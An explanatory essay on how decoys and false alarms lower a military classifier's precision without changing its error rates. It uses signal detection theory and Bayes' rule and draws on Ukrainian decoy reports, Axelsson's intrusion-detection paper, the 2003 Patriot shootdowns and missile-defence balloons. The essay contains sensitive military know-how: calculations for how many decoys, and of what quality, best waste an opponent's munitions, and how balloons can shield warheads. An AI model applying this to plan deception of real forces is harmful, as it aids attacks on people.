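# Decoys, false alarms and the share of real targets: how an enemy degrades a military classifier without fooling it more often

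## Targets, decoys and the two kinds of error

Armies put dummy weapons in the field so that an enemy spends ammunition and attention on them instead of on real equipment. RBC-Ukraine's *Ukraine and Russia increasingly using advanced tank decoys* describes footage of a Ukrainian drone approaching what look like Russian T-72 tanks. They are convincing from a distance, but closer in, rounded corners and missing detail show that they are inflatables. Forces News' *From bouncy castles to the battlefield* describes a decoy that did draw an attack. In a video that Russia released, a drone homes in on what looks like a Ukrainian M270 rocket launcher but is an inflatable designed by Viktor Talanov.

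A person or a piece of software has to judge whether each vehicle is real or a decoy. If the enemy puts out enough decoys, either can judge as accurately in the field as in testing and still waste most of the available missiles.

Armies have long used decoys. Ukrainska Pravda's *Destroy me quickly* recounts that a British camouflage unit under the film director Geoffrey Barkas used 500 dummy tanks and 150 dummy guns before the battle of El Alamein in 1942. In 1944 the US Army's "Ghost Army" added false radio traffic and loudspeakers to its inflatable tanks. Drones have given decoys a larger role. Michael Kofman of the Carnegie Endowment, cited in Militarnyi's *Russia Uses Chinese Inflatable Mock-Ups of Military Equipment to Distract Ukrainian Strikes* (2026), attributes this to constant aerial surveillance, which makes aircraft, launchers and tanks very hard to hide.

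### Who shoots, and at what

The *shooter* is the side that runs the classifier (the person or program that judges each object) and spends munitions or attention on whatever the classifier flags. The *deceiver* is the side that adds decoys or sets off false alarms. "Attacker" and "defender" would be confusing because the shooter attacks in one of the two main settings and defends in the other. When a missile force hunts launchers on the ground, the missile force is the shooter and the side protecting the launchers is the deceiver. When drones fly at a city, the air defence is the shooter and the side that sent the drones is the deceiver.

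A closer look also helps more in some settings than in others. The drone above the T-72s could fly closer. In ABC News' *Operation False Target*, a Ukrainian air defender who goes by Rosmaryn says his unit learns what kind of drone it faced only after shooting it down, because the differences are all inside.

A *real target* is an object that the shooter would want to hit if it knew what the object was: a working tank, a launcher, an armed drone. Finabel (2025), the European army interoperability centre, quotes US doctrine, which defines a *decoy* as "an imitation in any sense of a person, object, or phenomenon" intended to deceive enemy surveillance devices or mislead enemy evaluation. The definition is deliberately broad, and even a real tank can be a decoy. In Defense Express' *russian Forces Use Decoy Kozerog Launcher to Mislead Ukrainian Drone Reconnaissance (Video)*, a spokesman for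 Ukraine's 42nd Brigade says Russian troops disguised a damaged tank as the one that had just fired, while the working tank sat in a better-hidden shelter nearby.

*Clutter* means harmless objects that are there anyway. *Target detection in synthetic aperture radar imagery* (El-Darymli, McGuire and colleagues, 2018) gives buildings, vehicles, trees and terrain features as examples. A barn may fool a radar as thoroughly as a plywood howitzer does, but nobody built the barn for that purpose or will build more because it worked.

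### Kinds of fake

The simplest decoys only have to look right. Volunteers in western Ukraine told Ukrainska Pravda they made their first dummy anti-tank missile system from metal, drainpipe and wood. Inflatables are easier to move. Janes (2023) reported that the Czech firm Inflatech's inflatable Leopard 2A4 tank weighs 44 kg and that two people can set it up in ten minutes. The company claims it looks real to a small reconnaissance drone from about 1,500 metres. Other models also imitate heat or radar returns. The Chinese manufacturer Gauss advertises both, according to Militarnyi, along with heated inflatable hangars that suggest a vehicle is parked inside. These are sellers' descriptions and are weak evidence of what a thermal camera would show. Some decoys work by radio. Forces News mentions mock terminals for the Starlink satellite network and possible inflatables with transmitters on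 board. DSIAC's *An Overview of Decoys Used in the U.S. Military* (2023) covers decoys that mimic electromagnetic signatures and counter radar-guided missiles, including anti-ship missiles.

Russia sends decoy drones, the foam Gerbera and the wooden Parodiya, along with its armed Shaheds. According to Maurin (2026) in *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare*, both carry a Luneburg lens, a reflector that gives a small drone a radar signature close to the Shahed's. Ballistic missile designers have used decoys for longer and have terms for the different methods. CSIS's *Countermeasures, Penetration Aids, and Missile Defense* separates imitation, in which the decoy copies the warhead, from antisimulation, in which a covering disguises the warhead itself. It also describes "traffic decoys", which copy the warhead imperfectly but come in far larger numbers.

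A deceiver can also trigger a sensor on purpose without using an object. In January 2025, Édouard Maurin was in a command post at Pokrovsk when he made a radio call for the Russians to overhear, pretending to be in a trench and asking for help. Two minutes later, a drone's thermal camera showed two soldiers and an unarmed third person, apparently a prisoner, coming out of a bunker to check the trench. The Russian listening post had worked properly, but it had picked up a false message. Maurin, who now runs a decoy company, writes that he observed a human reaction and is only proposing that automated classifiers could be affected similarly. УНН's *росіяни почали розставляти манекени солдатів на ТОТ, щоб обдурити українські дрони* (2026), a Ukrainian news agency report, describes Russian forces already trying to distract drones with machine vision by setting up false firing positions with mannequins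 in them.

### The four outcomes

Suppose 100 vehicles reach the shooter's classifier, 20 of them real tanks and 80 decoys. The classifier can correctly identify a tank or a decoy, mistake a tank for a decoy, or mistake a decoy for a tank.

| | Real tank | Decoy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Classifier calls it real** | 18 (hits) | 8 (false alarms) | 26 |
| **Classifier calls it fake** | 2 (misses) | 72 (correct rejections) | 74 |
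| **Total** | 20 | 80 | 100 |

A miss leaves a real tank in action. A false alarm costs a missile, or at least somebody's time. Four proportions describe the table:

- The *detection rate* is the share of real targets that the classifier calls real: 18 of 20, or 90 percent.
- The *false-alarm rate* is the share of fakes that it calls real: 8 of 80, or 10 percent.
- *Prevalence*, or the base rate, is the share of real targets among all the objects judged: 20 of 100, or 20 percent.
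- *Precision* is the share of objects called real that are real: 18 of 26, or 69 percent.

The classifier classifies 90 of the 100 vehicles correctly, yet nearly a third of the ones it picks out are decoys. The detection rate and the false-alarm rate are each calculated from a single column, so neither depends on how many vehicles are in the other column. Precision is calculated from the top row, which combines hits and false alarms, so it also depends on prevalence. The next section works through the formula. The deceiver partly controls prevalence, and the *decoy ratio*, the number of decoys per real target, measures its effort. Here the ratio is 4.

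The *likelihood ratio* is the detection rate divided by the false-alarm rate, here 90/10 = 9. It measures how much a verdict of "real" raises the odds that the object is real. Before the verdict, the odds were 20 to 80, or 1 to 4. Among the vehicles called real, they are 18 to 8, or 9 to 4, which is nine times as high.

Clutter that reaches the classifier belongs in the same column as the decoys, though it usually has its own false-alarm rate. A classifier might mistake one tractor in a hundred for a target, but one good inflatable decoy in three. A single false-alarm rate for the whole column is therefore an average that changes with the mix of clutter and decoys.

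### Scores and thresholds

Many classifiers score each object by how much it resembles a target. The system calls an object real if its score is above a *threshold* and fake if it is below. Signal detection theory is the standard way to describe this, and psychologists also apply it to human observers. *Beyond detection rate* (Skinner and Giesbrecht, 2025) gives a short account of the theory.

The scores of fakes and real targets form two bell curves along the same horizontal axis, with the real-target curve further to the right. The curves overlap because some decoys look very good and some real tanks are half hidden under nets. A vertical line marks the threshold. The area under the real-target curve to the right of this line is the detection rate, and the area under the fake curve to the right of it is the false-alarm rate. The distance between the two peaks, which the theory calls sensitivity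 and writes *d′*, measures how well the classifier can tell real targets from fakes.

If two curves of equal width have peaks 2.56 standard deviations apart, a threshold midway between them gives the 90 and 10 percent rates in the table. Raising the threshold by half a standard deviation lowers the detection rate to 78 percent and the false-alarm rate to 4 percent, so the shooter flags about 16 tanks and 3 decoys among the 100 vehicles. Lowering it by half a standard deviation from the midpoint raises the rates to 96 and 22 percent, or about 19 tanks and 17 decoys. The classifier's ability to tell tanks from decoys is the same in all three cases, and moving the threshold only trades missed tanks for false alarms. The best threshold depends on the enemy's mix of tanks and decoys and on how much harm each kind of error does.

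Each threshold produces one pair of rates, called an *operating point*. The *ROC curve* (for "receiver operating characteristic") joins all of a classifier's possible operating points. *Parsimonious estimation of signal detection models from confidence ratings* presents it in the usual way, with the false-alarm rate on the horizontal axis and the detection rate on the vertical. Both rates are zero at the highest threshold, where the system calls nothing real, and 100 percent at the lowest, where it calls everything real. Between those two points, a useful classifier's curve bows towards the top left corner, where a classifier would find every target and accept no fakes. Guessing produces a straight diagonal line.

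More convincing decoys push the fake curve to the right, so that it overlaps more with the real one and the ROC curve moves towards the diagonal. Adding more decoys of the old quality changes neither bell curve, because each describes the spread of scores within its own kind, regardless of how many objects there are. The ROC curve therefore stays where it was. Skinner and Giesbrecht hold the proportions of the two kinds constant in their account, which is reasonable in a laboratory, where the experimenter decides how often a signal appears, but on a battlefield the enemy has a large influence on those proportions.

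### What counts as a candidate

The table began with 100 vehicles that had already been picked out of an image. A camera or radar produces the image, and an earlier stage of processing decides which spots in it to classify.

The classic design was developed at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory for synthetic aperture radar (SAR), which images the ground from a moving aircraft or satellite. *Performance of a High-Resolution Polarimetric SAR Automatic Target Recognition System* (Novak, Owirka and Netishen, 1993) describes its three stages. A *prescreener* compares the brightness of each cell in the image with the mean and spread of 80 cells around it, and selects those that stand out far enough as candidates. A *discriminator* examines each candidate's texture and discards natural clutter such as trees. A *classifier* then compares the remaining candidates with stored images of a tank, an armoured personnel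 carrier and a howitzer, and rejects any that match none of them well enough.

The authors ran 5 square kilometres of clutter through the system, along with 162 targets under radar camouflage. (They also had 177 uncamouflaged targets, but had used those to train the system, which duly found every one.) The prescreener let through about 30 false alarms per square kilometre, the discriminator cut that to 3 and the classifier to 0.3. The share of camouflaged targets still in play went from 82 percent to 75 to 70. Applied to an imaginary area of 100 square kilometres with ten camouflaged vehicles in it, these figures give:

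| After this stage | Real targets left, of 10 | False alarms left | Share of candidates that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prescreening | 8.2 | 3,000 | 0.3% |
| Discrimination | 7.5 | 300 | 2.4% |
| Classification | 7.0 | 30 | 19% |

So the prevalence is 0.3 percent for the discriminator and 2.4 percent for the classifier, over the same ground with the same ten vehicles. The 19 percent in the last row is the precision of the whole chain. The classifier alone passed 93 percent of the camouflaged targets that reached it and roughly 10 percent of the false alarms, close to the invented numbers above. The 10 percent is uncertain because it rests on only about fifteen false alarms (five square kilometres at 3 per square kilometre), of which the classifier passed one or two. The paper's own breakdown of verdicts puts the figure at 14 percent.

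Cameras raise the same issue on a larger scale. Lin, Goyal and colleagues (2017), in *Focal Loss for Dense Object Detection*, noted that a one-stage image detector in practice often evaluates about 100,000 locations per image, only a few of which contain an object. A detector with a separate proposal stage narrows these to one or two thousand before classification. If an image contains five vehicles, prevalence is about 0.005 percent for the one-stage detector and at least 0.25 percent for the detector with a proposal stage.

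Published rates therefore mean little unless the reader knows what was counted. Radar papers often report false alarms per square kilometre, as Novak and colleagues did, but this density is not the share of fakes accepted. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025) observe in *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* that early papers often used "detection" to mean prescreening alone, whereas later ones include discrimination. From here on, prevalence always means the share of real targets among the objects that reach the classifier.

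The early stages remove most clutter because it does not much resemble a target. A decoy is built to resemble one, and a good decoy should survive to the last stage, so fifty decoys can change the classifier's workload more than thousands of trees do. The early stages can also discard real targets, which the later stages cannot recover. *A Large-Scale Multi-Institutional Evaluation of Advanced Discrimination Algorithms for Buried Threat Detection* (2018) describes this limitation in ground-penetrating radar used to find buried explosives, where the later algorithms examine only the locations that the prescreener has marked and so cannot find anything it missed.

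A deceiver can use both effects at once. The 42nd Brigade found a dummy Kozerog launcher standing in plain view, and its spokesman told Defense Express that Russian crews often set up their actual firing positions close to such dummies, under much better concealment. A drone operator searching for the source of incoming fire may then find the dummy first. If the search stops there, the only candidate is a dummy and the prevalence is zero, even though a working launcher is a short distance away. The brigade's soldiers recognised this dummy, but the brigade cannot know how many others passed for real.

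## How adding fakes lowers precision

The 100 vehicles in the earlier table were 20 tanks and 80 decoys, and 69 percent of the vehicles the classifier called real were tanks. Suppose the deceiver sets out another 80 decoys of the same quality. The classifier's error rates stay the same, so it still finds 18 of the 20 tanks and still accepts one decoy in ten, but that now means 16 decoys instead of 8. It flags 34 vehicles as real, and only 53 percent of them are tanks.

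### Precision in terms of odds

This is a case of Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of something after new evidence from its probability beforehand. The rule is simplest with odds. The number of hits is the number of real targets times the detection rate, and the number of false alarms is the number of fakes times the false-alarm rate. Dividing hits by false alarms gives the odds that a flagged object is real:

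odds = (real targets × detection rate) / (fakes × false-alarm rate)

or, regrouped,

odds = (real targets / fakes) × likelihood ratio

The deceiver changes the first factor by adding decoys. The second factor depends on the classifier and on how convincing the fakes are. Doubling the number of fakes halves the first factor and does not change the second, so it halves the odds. In the tank example, the odds fell from 18:8 to 18:16. The deceiver could also have halved the odds by hiding half of its tanks so well that they never reached the classifier.

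Precision is the odds divided by one plus the odds. With *L* for the likelihood ratio and *k* for the number of fakes per real target, this becomes:

precision = L / (L + k)

*The Effect of Class Imbalance on Precision-Recall Curves* (Williams, 2020) derives an equivalent formula and checks it by simulation. Williams trained a simple classifier on artificial data and measured its precision at each detection rate on 5,000 positive and 5,000 negative cases. He then used those results to predict the precision with ten negatives for every positive. The predictions agreed well with a test on 500 positives and 5,000 negatives. A shooter that knows its classifier's detection and false-alarm rates can therefore calculate the precision for any mix without a new test, provided the extra fakes are of the same kind as the ones it tested.

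### Why accuracy misleads

Suppose a classifier with a detection rate of 90 percent and a false-alarm rate of 5 percent is given 100 real targets. Its likelihood ratio is 18. *Accuracy* is the share of all objects, real and fake, that it judges correctly.

| Fakes | Hits | False alarms | Precision | Accuracy | Accuracy of calling everything fake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90 | 5 | 95% | 92.5% | 50% |
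| 900 | 90 | 45 | 67% | 94.5% | 90% |
| 9,900 | 90 | 495 | 15% | 95.0% | 99% |

From the first row to the last, precision falls from 95 to 15 percent while accuracy rises. Accuracy is the average of the detection rate (90 percent) and the share of fakes that the classifier correctly rejects (95 percent), weighted by the numbers of real targets and fakes. As the fakes multiply, accuracy moves towards 95 percent. In the last row, the classifier correctly rejects 9,405 fakes, which far outnumber all the other results in the calculation, including the 495 false alarms.

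Adding decoys can raise accuracy, lower it or leave it unchanged. In the tank example, the classifier recognised 90 percent of tanks and 90 percent of decoys, so its accuracy would have been 90 percent with any number of decoys. Accuracy would fall for a classifier that recognised tanks better than it recognised decoys. In every case, accuracy mostly reflects performance on whichever kind of object is more common.

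The last column of the table gives the accuracy of a system that calls every object fake. It never finds a tank, but on the third mix it is 99 percent accurate, four points higher than the working classifier. An army that chose the most accurate system for that mix would therefore choose this one. *Reasoning-Enhanced Rare-Event Prediction with Balanced Outcome Correction* (2026) likewise points out that a model can reach 99 percent accuracy on rare events without detecting any of them.

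Researchers who work with rare cases therefore report other measures. *Wolff-Parkinson-White Detection at 471:1 Class Imbalance* (2026) covers a heart disorder, using data with about 471 negative cases for each positive one. It uses average precision, which summarises precision across all thresholds, to choose between models. It also reports the area under the ROC curve, which does not depend on the mix, and warns against comparing average precision between datasets with different prevalence. At 471 to 1, the classifier in the table would have a precision of 18/489, or just under 4 percent.

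Precision reported alone can also mislead. A classifier that flagged only the most obvious of 100 tanks would have perfect precision but miss the other 99. In *A Framework for the Evaluation of Intrusion Detection Systems*, Cárdenas, Baras and Seamon (2006) proposed plotting the detection rate against precision, with a separate curve for each base rate the user thinks possible.

They also showed that, on an ordinary ROC graph, all operating points with the same precision lie on a straight line through the bottom left corner, because those points have the same likelihood ratio. Adding fakes moves neither the lines nor the ROC curve, but it lowers the precision that each line represents. The line for a likelihood ratio of 18 represents 95 percent precision with one fake per target, 67 percent with nine and 15 percent with 99. A ROC curve measured before the decoys arrived can therefore still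 be correct, but it doesn't show how many shots will be wasted.

### How many fakes the deceiver needs

Turning the formula round gives the number of fakes that will push precision down to a chosen level *p*:

fakes = real targets × likelihood ratio × (1 − p) / p

With a likelihood ratio of 18, the deceiver needs 2 fakes per real target to lower precision to 90 percent, 6 to lower it to 75 percent, 18 for 50 percent and 162 for 10 percent. A deceiver with 100 tanks therefore needs 1,800 decoys to make half of the flagged objects fake.

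The effect on the shooter depends on how many missiles it has. Assume that it fires one missile at each flagged object and that every missile hits. With unlimited missiles, it destroys 90 of the 100 tanks regardless of the number of fakes, because fakes of this kind do not change the detection rate. But it needs 95 missiles in the first row of the table and 585 in the last. If it has only 100 missiles and picks among the flagged objects at random, it destroys an average of about 67 tanks when there are 900 fakes and 15 when there are 9,900.

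The number of missiles per destroyed tank is 1 + k/L, which rises linearly as the deceiver adds fakes. Precision falls quickly at first and then flattens out, so going from 99 to 100 fakes per target lowers it by only about a tenth of a percentage point. The extra decoy can still be worth building, because it draws 0.05 missiles on average, the same as the first.

The shooter gains most by cutting false alarms. At a detection rate of 90 percent, lowering the false-alarm rate from 5 to 1 percent raises the likelihood ratio from 18 to 90, so the deceiver needs 90 fakes per target instead of 18 to bring precision down to 50 percent. Raising the detection rate to 100 percent, with false alarms still at 5 percent, raises the ratio only from 18 to 20.

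A second check also raises precision. If the shooter fires only at objects that pass two independent checks with the same rates, the likelihood ratios multiply to 324. With 9,900 fakes, 81 tanks and about 25 decoys would pass both checks, a precision of 77 percent. The checks are unlikely to be fully independent, however, because a decoy with the right outline will still have it when the same camera looks again. The second check would therefore have to examine something different, such as heat or movement.

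Destroying real tanks also lowers precision in later rounds. In the example with 900 fakes, the first round of firing destroys 90 tanks and 45 decoys, leaving 10 tanks and 855 decoys. If the classifier's rates were the same in a second round, precision would be 17 percent. It would probably be lower, since the classifier missed the surviving tanks the first time.

Williams notes that precision tends to zero as real cases become rarer whenever the false-alarm rate is above zero. Even a classifier with a likelihood ratio of 18,000 drops to 50 percent precision when it faces 18,000 fakes per target. The deceiver is limited by the money, people and vehicles needed to make the fakes and put them in place. At a false-alarm rate of 5 percent, it takes 20 fakes on average to waste one missile, so on money alone the deceiver comes out ahead if 20 fakes cost less than a missile. Classifiers usually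 mistake decoys for targets more often than they mistake clutter, so fewer decoys are needed. The next section covers how convincing they have to be.

### Axelsson's intrusion alarms

The best-known application of this arithmetic to security is Axelsson's 1999 paper on software that monitors computers for break-ins, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000) is a longer version. Axelsson starts with a medical test that gives the right answer for 99 percent of sick people and 99 percent of healthy people, for a disease that one person in 10,000 has. Someone who tests positive has only about a 1 percent chance of being ill, because prior odds of 1 to 9,999 multiplied by a likelihood ratio of 99 give odds of 1 to 101. Most people guess far higher because they ignore how rare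 the disease is, a mistake called the *base-rate fallacy*.

He then imagined a small site with a few dozen computers and users. He assumed it produced a million log records and suffered two attempted intrusions a day, each leaving traces in ten records. If ten records make one event, two of the 100,000 daily events are intrusions, or about one for every 50,000 harmless events.

Even with a detection rate of 100 percent, the software needs a false-alarm rate of about 1 in 100,000 for most of its alarms to be real. At that rate it produces two genuine alarms and one false one on an average day, a precision of about 66 percent. If the detection rate drops to 70 percent, precision falls only to 58 percent. But if the false-alarm rate rises to 1 in 1,000, there are about 100 false alarms a day and precision is around 2 percent. The detector would then be nearly useless here, even though most engineers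 would be pleased with that false-alarm rate. Axelsson concluded that such software is limited much more by how well it suppresses false alarms than by how well it recognises intrusions.

He compared this requirement with the published tests of the time. Several systems had false-alarm rates ten to a thousand times too high, and he estimated that between one in ten and one in a thousand of their alarms would be real. A few systems nearly met the requirement. The comparison is rough because the tests counted events differently and he had to rescale some of the results. He also acknowledged that his figure of two intrusions a day was an estimate, but the same calculation can be done with better figures.

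Axelsson treated the base rate as a property of the site. He allowed for intruders who vary their methods to avoid detection, but not for intruders who try to change the ratio of harmless events to intrusions. He expected that ratio to get worse because faster computers would produce more log records.

Cárdenas and colleagues model an intruder that can influence all three quantities. It can change the base rate by attacking more or less often, and lower the detection rate by evading the detector. It can also send harmless traffic designed to trigger alarms, which they count as an increase in the false-alarm rate. They call it a "chosen-intrusion rate attack" when the intruder can set the base rate at any level. The intruder lowers precision most by choosing the lowest base rate available.

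An intruder can make each alarm less believable by breaking in less often, but that means giving up break-ins. A deceiver who sets out ten decoys for every tank lowers the prevalence of real targets just as effectively and keeps all of its tanks.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The same arithmetic helps explain two friendly-fire shootdowns during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, although nobody was trying to deceive anyone. Patriot is a US Army system that fires guided missiles at aircraft and incoming missiles. Its job in the invasion was to stop Iraqi ballistic missiles, but batteries could also defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US Secretary of Defense, reported that Patriots engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending. It counted eight engagements as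 successes and the ninth as a probable success. But Patriots also shot down two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three crew members.

Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the 30 days of the campaign. The panel described this as a "4,000-to-1 friendly-to-enemy ratio". *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), by an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory who investigated the incidents for the Army, reports 11 engagements by US Patriot units. Nine were against missiles and two were against friendly aircraft, so precision was 9 out of 11, or 82 percent.

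If each sortie counts as one object for the batteries to judge, the false-alarm rate was 2 in 41,000, or about 1 in 20,000. At the 5 percent rate in the earlier example, the batteries would have flagged about 2,000 friendly aircraft. Patriot's false-alarm rate was about a thousand times lower, yet nearly a fifth of its engagements were against friendly aircraft.

These rates are only approximate. Many sorties may never have come within range of a Patriot, and several batteries may have tracked the same aircraft many times. The Defense Science Board estimated that some 60 Patriot fire units could have made millions of observations of friendly aircraft, and pointed out that even very improbable failures could then lead to a shootdown. On that count, the error rate per observation was around one in a million or lower. The sample of engagements is also small. With two errors in eleven, the underlying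 share of mistaken engagements could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 52 percent.

The panel found that Patriot's largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks but not the conditions in Iraq. If Iraq had fired 900 missiles at the defended areas instead of nine, and the batteries had hit them all and made the same two mistakes, precision would have risen from 82 to 99.8 percent. The Tornado and the F/A-18 would still have been lost. Having more enemy missiles to hit raises precision, but the number of friendly aircraft shot down depends on how many are flying and how often the system mistakes one for a missile. The higher precision would be an excellent result for a shooter worried about wasted munitions but no improvement for one worried about its own pilots.

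Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* attributes this ratio to the coalition's own air superiority, which meant that many friendly aircraft were in the sky and few enemy missiles. The enemy did not arrange this, and the aircraft crews wanted the batteries to identify them correctly, so the aircraft were clutter rather than decoys.

The ratio created many opportunities for a mistake, but the batteries also had specific trouble telling friend from foe. In the first case, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the British inquiry, Patriot's computer classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile while it was descending towards its base in Kuwait. The computer's criteria were very broad because they covered many kinds of anti-radiation missile from around the world, not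 just those Iraq might have. The aircraft's IFF ("identification friend or foe"), a transponder that answers a coded radio challenge, did not reply. The inquiry thought a power failure was the most likely reason, and the crew did not know of any fault. An encrypted reply would have prevented the engagement.

The battery had also not loaded the codes for a second, unencrypted IFF mode, and its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the soldiers had a poor picture of the surrounding airspace. They had about a minute to decide, and their training had not focused on recognising false alarms. The inquiry thought that if they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

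*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) reports that before the F/A-18 was lost, commanders had already told batteries to keep their launchers on standby so that someone could take a second look before the system fired. Radar interference then produced a false ballistic missile track. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare them, but the batteries were in automatic mode and the first available launcher fired. Brookings, citing a 2019 study by the Center for Naval Analyses, describes the last step differently, saying that an operator approved the system's recommendation without checking it independently. In either version, the second look did not work as a separate test, so it did little to raise the likelihood ratio.

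Patriot had confused aircraft with missiles before 2003. Hawley writes that a series of operational tests had shown that Patriot could misclassify what it was tracking, and that later software upgrades did not fully fix the problem. The Arms Control Association's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited* reports that Patriot targeted friendly aircraft twice in a joint evaluation in March 2000, and that an exercise in April 2002 again produced simulated engagements of friendly forces. The Defense Science Board also complained that the encrypted IFF mode had performed badly in many training exercises, and was puzzled that nobody had fixed it.

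## How closely a decoy must resemble the real thing

When the enemy sets out more decoys of a kind the shooter has already tested against, only the share of real targets changes. Machine learning researchers call this *label shift*, meaning that the proportions of the classes change but the objects within each class look the same as before.

The enemy can also change the detection and false-alarm rates. A new decoy that fools the classifier more often raises the average false-alarm rate, and disguising tanks as something harmless lowers the detection rate. In both cases the classifier's accuracy changes, so the old test no longer predicts how it will perform.

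### More fakes, better fakes and disguised targets

With several types of fake on the battlefield, such as tractors, plywood guns and inflatable tanks, the overall false-alarm rate is a weighted average:

average false-alarm rate = sum over all types of (that type's share of the fakes × that type's false-alarm rate)

Adding inflatable decoys to a field of tractors changes the classifier's average false-alarm rate, even if it handles each inflatable and each tractor exactly as it did in testing. The shooter can still use its test results if it has measured inflatables and tractors separately and knows roughly how many of each there are.

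In the earlier example with 100 tanks and 900 fakes, precision was 67 percent. Suppose those fakes are all clutter, which the classifier mistakes for tanks 5 percent of the time, and the enemy adds 100 decoys that it mistakes for tanks half the time. The decoys make up a tenth of the 1,000 fakes, so the average false-alarm rate becomes 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 50 = 9.5 percent. False alarms rise from 45 to 95, and precision drops to 49 percent. Adding 100 pieces of clutter instead would have lowered precision only to 64 percent.

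To do as much damage as those 100 decoys, the enemy would need to add 1,000 pieces of ordinary clutter, which the classifier mistakes for targets 5 percent of the time. Either addition produces 50 more false alarms, so the shooter wastes 50 more missiles. Accuracy doesn't reliably reflect this damage, since it falls from 94.5 to 90.5 percent with the decoys but rises slightly, to 94.8 percent, with the extra clutter.

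The same averaging affects systems that nobody is trying to fool. Reifschneider (2026), in *When appearance and motion disagree*, tested a way of protecting ports against attacks by uncrewed boats. The method wrongly flagged 4.9 percent of harmless traffic overall but 12.3 percent of recreational craft. Recreational craft made up at most 40 percent of that traffic, since a larger share would by itself have pushed the overall rate above 4.9 percent. In a marina with only recreational craft of the same kinds, the same software would have a false-alarm rate of 12.3 percent.

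Disguising real targets lowers precision, as adding clutter does, but it also makes the shooter miss more targets. Suppose camouflage halves the detection rate for tanks, to 45 percent. With the original 900 pieces of clutter, the shooter now flags 45 tanks and 45 pieces of clutter. Precision is 50 percent, the same as if the deceiver had doubled the clutter, but the shooter misses 55 tanks instead of 10.

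A test can separate the effects of lookalikes and disguises by introducing them one at a time. Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026) did this in *Consensus Within, Competition Between*, using a simulation in which teams of language models defend an area against drones. They first added a bird and two civilian drones that approach the area much as intruders do, changing nothing else in each episode. They then reran the episodes with the real intruders shown to the models as drones built from taxidermy birds.

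### How good a decoy is worth building

A decoy has to resemble a target in whatever the shooter's sensor measures. A decoy that the sensor cannot detect causes no false alarms. War Room, the US Army War College's online journal, argues that decoys for small infantry units should imitate radios, because an enemy's electronic warfare equipment can easily find the real ones. The US Navy's first decoys for the Polaris submarine missile took nearly three years to deliver, but according to an official history cited by CSIS, they were too small for the low-frequency radars of the Soviet Galosh defence system to detect.

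An imperfect decoy can still pass as a real target. Suppose a classifier passes 90 percent of real targets and 5 percent of clutter, and its scores for each follow bell curves of equal width. The peak for real targets is then about 2.9 standard deviations above the peak for clutter, and the peak for decoys lies somewhere between them. The table shows how often a decoy passes for different positions of its peak between those two, if the shooter keeps the same threshold.

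| How far the decoy's peak is from clutter to target | Share called real | Decoys needed for 50 false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| No distance (looks like clutter) | 5% | 1,000 |
| A quarter | 18% | 277 |
| Half | 43% | 117 |
| Three quarters | 71% | 71 |
| All the way (looks like a target) | 90% | 56 |

Even a decoy indistinguishable from a tank passes only 90 percent of the time, because the classifier also rejects a tenth of the real tanks. Closing the first quarter of the gap between clutter and a real tank makes each object 3.6 times as effective, while closing the last quarter makes it only 1.3 times as effective. A deceiver who already has a decoy three-quarters of the way there should therefore pay at most about 27 percent more for a perfect one. The exact figures depend on the threshold and the assumed bell curves, and real scores are often less regular.

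To choose between designs, the deceiver can compare their *cost per false alarm*, the cost of one decoy divided by its false-alarm rate. Suppose a crude dummy costs $1,000 and passes as real 5 percent of the time, while a detailed one costs $8,000 and passes half the time. The crude dummy costs $20,000 per false alarm and the detailed one $16,000. The detailed one passes ten times as often, so it is the better buy as long as it costs less than ten times as much.

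Transport and labour costs favour the detailed decoy. If moving and setting up either kind adds $1,000 per decoy, each false alarm costs $40,000 with crude decoys and $18,000 with detailed ones. Crude decoys do better where they are easy to put in place and the enemy does not look closely. War on the Rocks describes footage of mannequins in a Ukrainian trench south of Kharkiv drawing fire from Russian tanks.

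On a missile, the main limit is the weight and space a decoy takes up. CSIS reports that decoys and chaff (reflective material that clutters a radar picture) could roughly triple the weight of a payload. By the mid-1960s, US Air Force engineers had begun to prefer putting several warheads on one missile. An extra warhead cost about as much as a good decoy, was more certain to get through, and could destroy a target. When a convincing fake costs nearly as much as the real thing, the deceiver may do better to build more real ones. The Air Force still worked on decoys in the 1970s, both exact replicas and cheap "traffic decoys", some packed in small glass cylinders.

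### Warheads inside balloons

Light decoys work best in space. An intercontinental missile's engines burn for three to five minutes, after which a warhead fired from North Korea at the United States coasts above the atmosphere for 20 to 30 minutes. The American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025), a study by a panel of physicists and engineers, explains that with no air to slow it down, a balloon of metal-coated plastic follows the same path as a heavy warhead. The air separates such decoys from the warhead only during re-entry, about ten seconds before the warhead explodes.

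A missile defence has to find a warhead about a metre long in a cloud that also contains the missile's last stage, insulation and other debris. Specialists call this *discrimination*. *JASON on BMD Midcourse Discrimination (2010)* (Aftergood, 2016) quotes a definition by JASON, a panel of scientists that advises the US government. The definition covers both decoys and the objects that normally accompany a warhead. Those objects are clutter, but an attacker can produce more of them on purpose. According to the American Physical Society, North Korea has shown that it can deliberately break up a rocket stage. If it did this with the last stage of an intercontinental missile, the fragments could look much like a warhead on radar.

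A designer who relies on imitation has to make a balloon look like a warhead to radar, infrared and visible-light sensors. In antisimulation, the designer puts the warhead inside a balloon and releases empty balloons with it, so the warhead only has to look like a balloon. This moves the warhead's bell curve towards the decoys' instead of the other way round.

The balloons do not have to match each other either. The American Physical Society describes releasing objects with different shapes, coatings, temperatures and ways of tumbling. The warhead is then one of many dissimilar objects, and the defender has no standard appearance to search for. If the balloon around the warhead is large enough, an interceptor may hit the balloon but not strike the warhead squarely enough to disable it.

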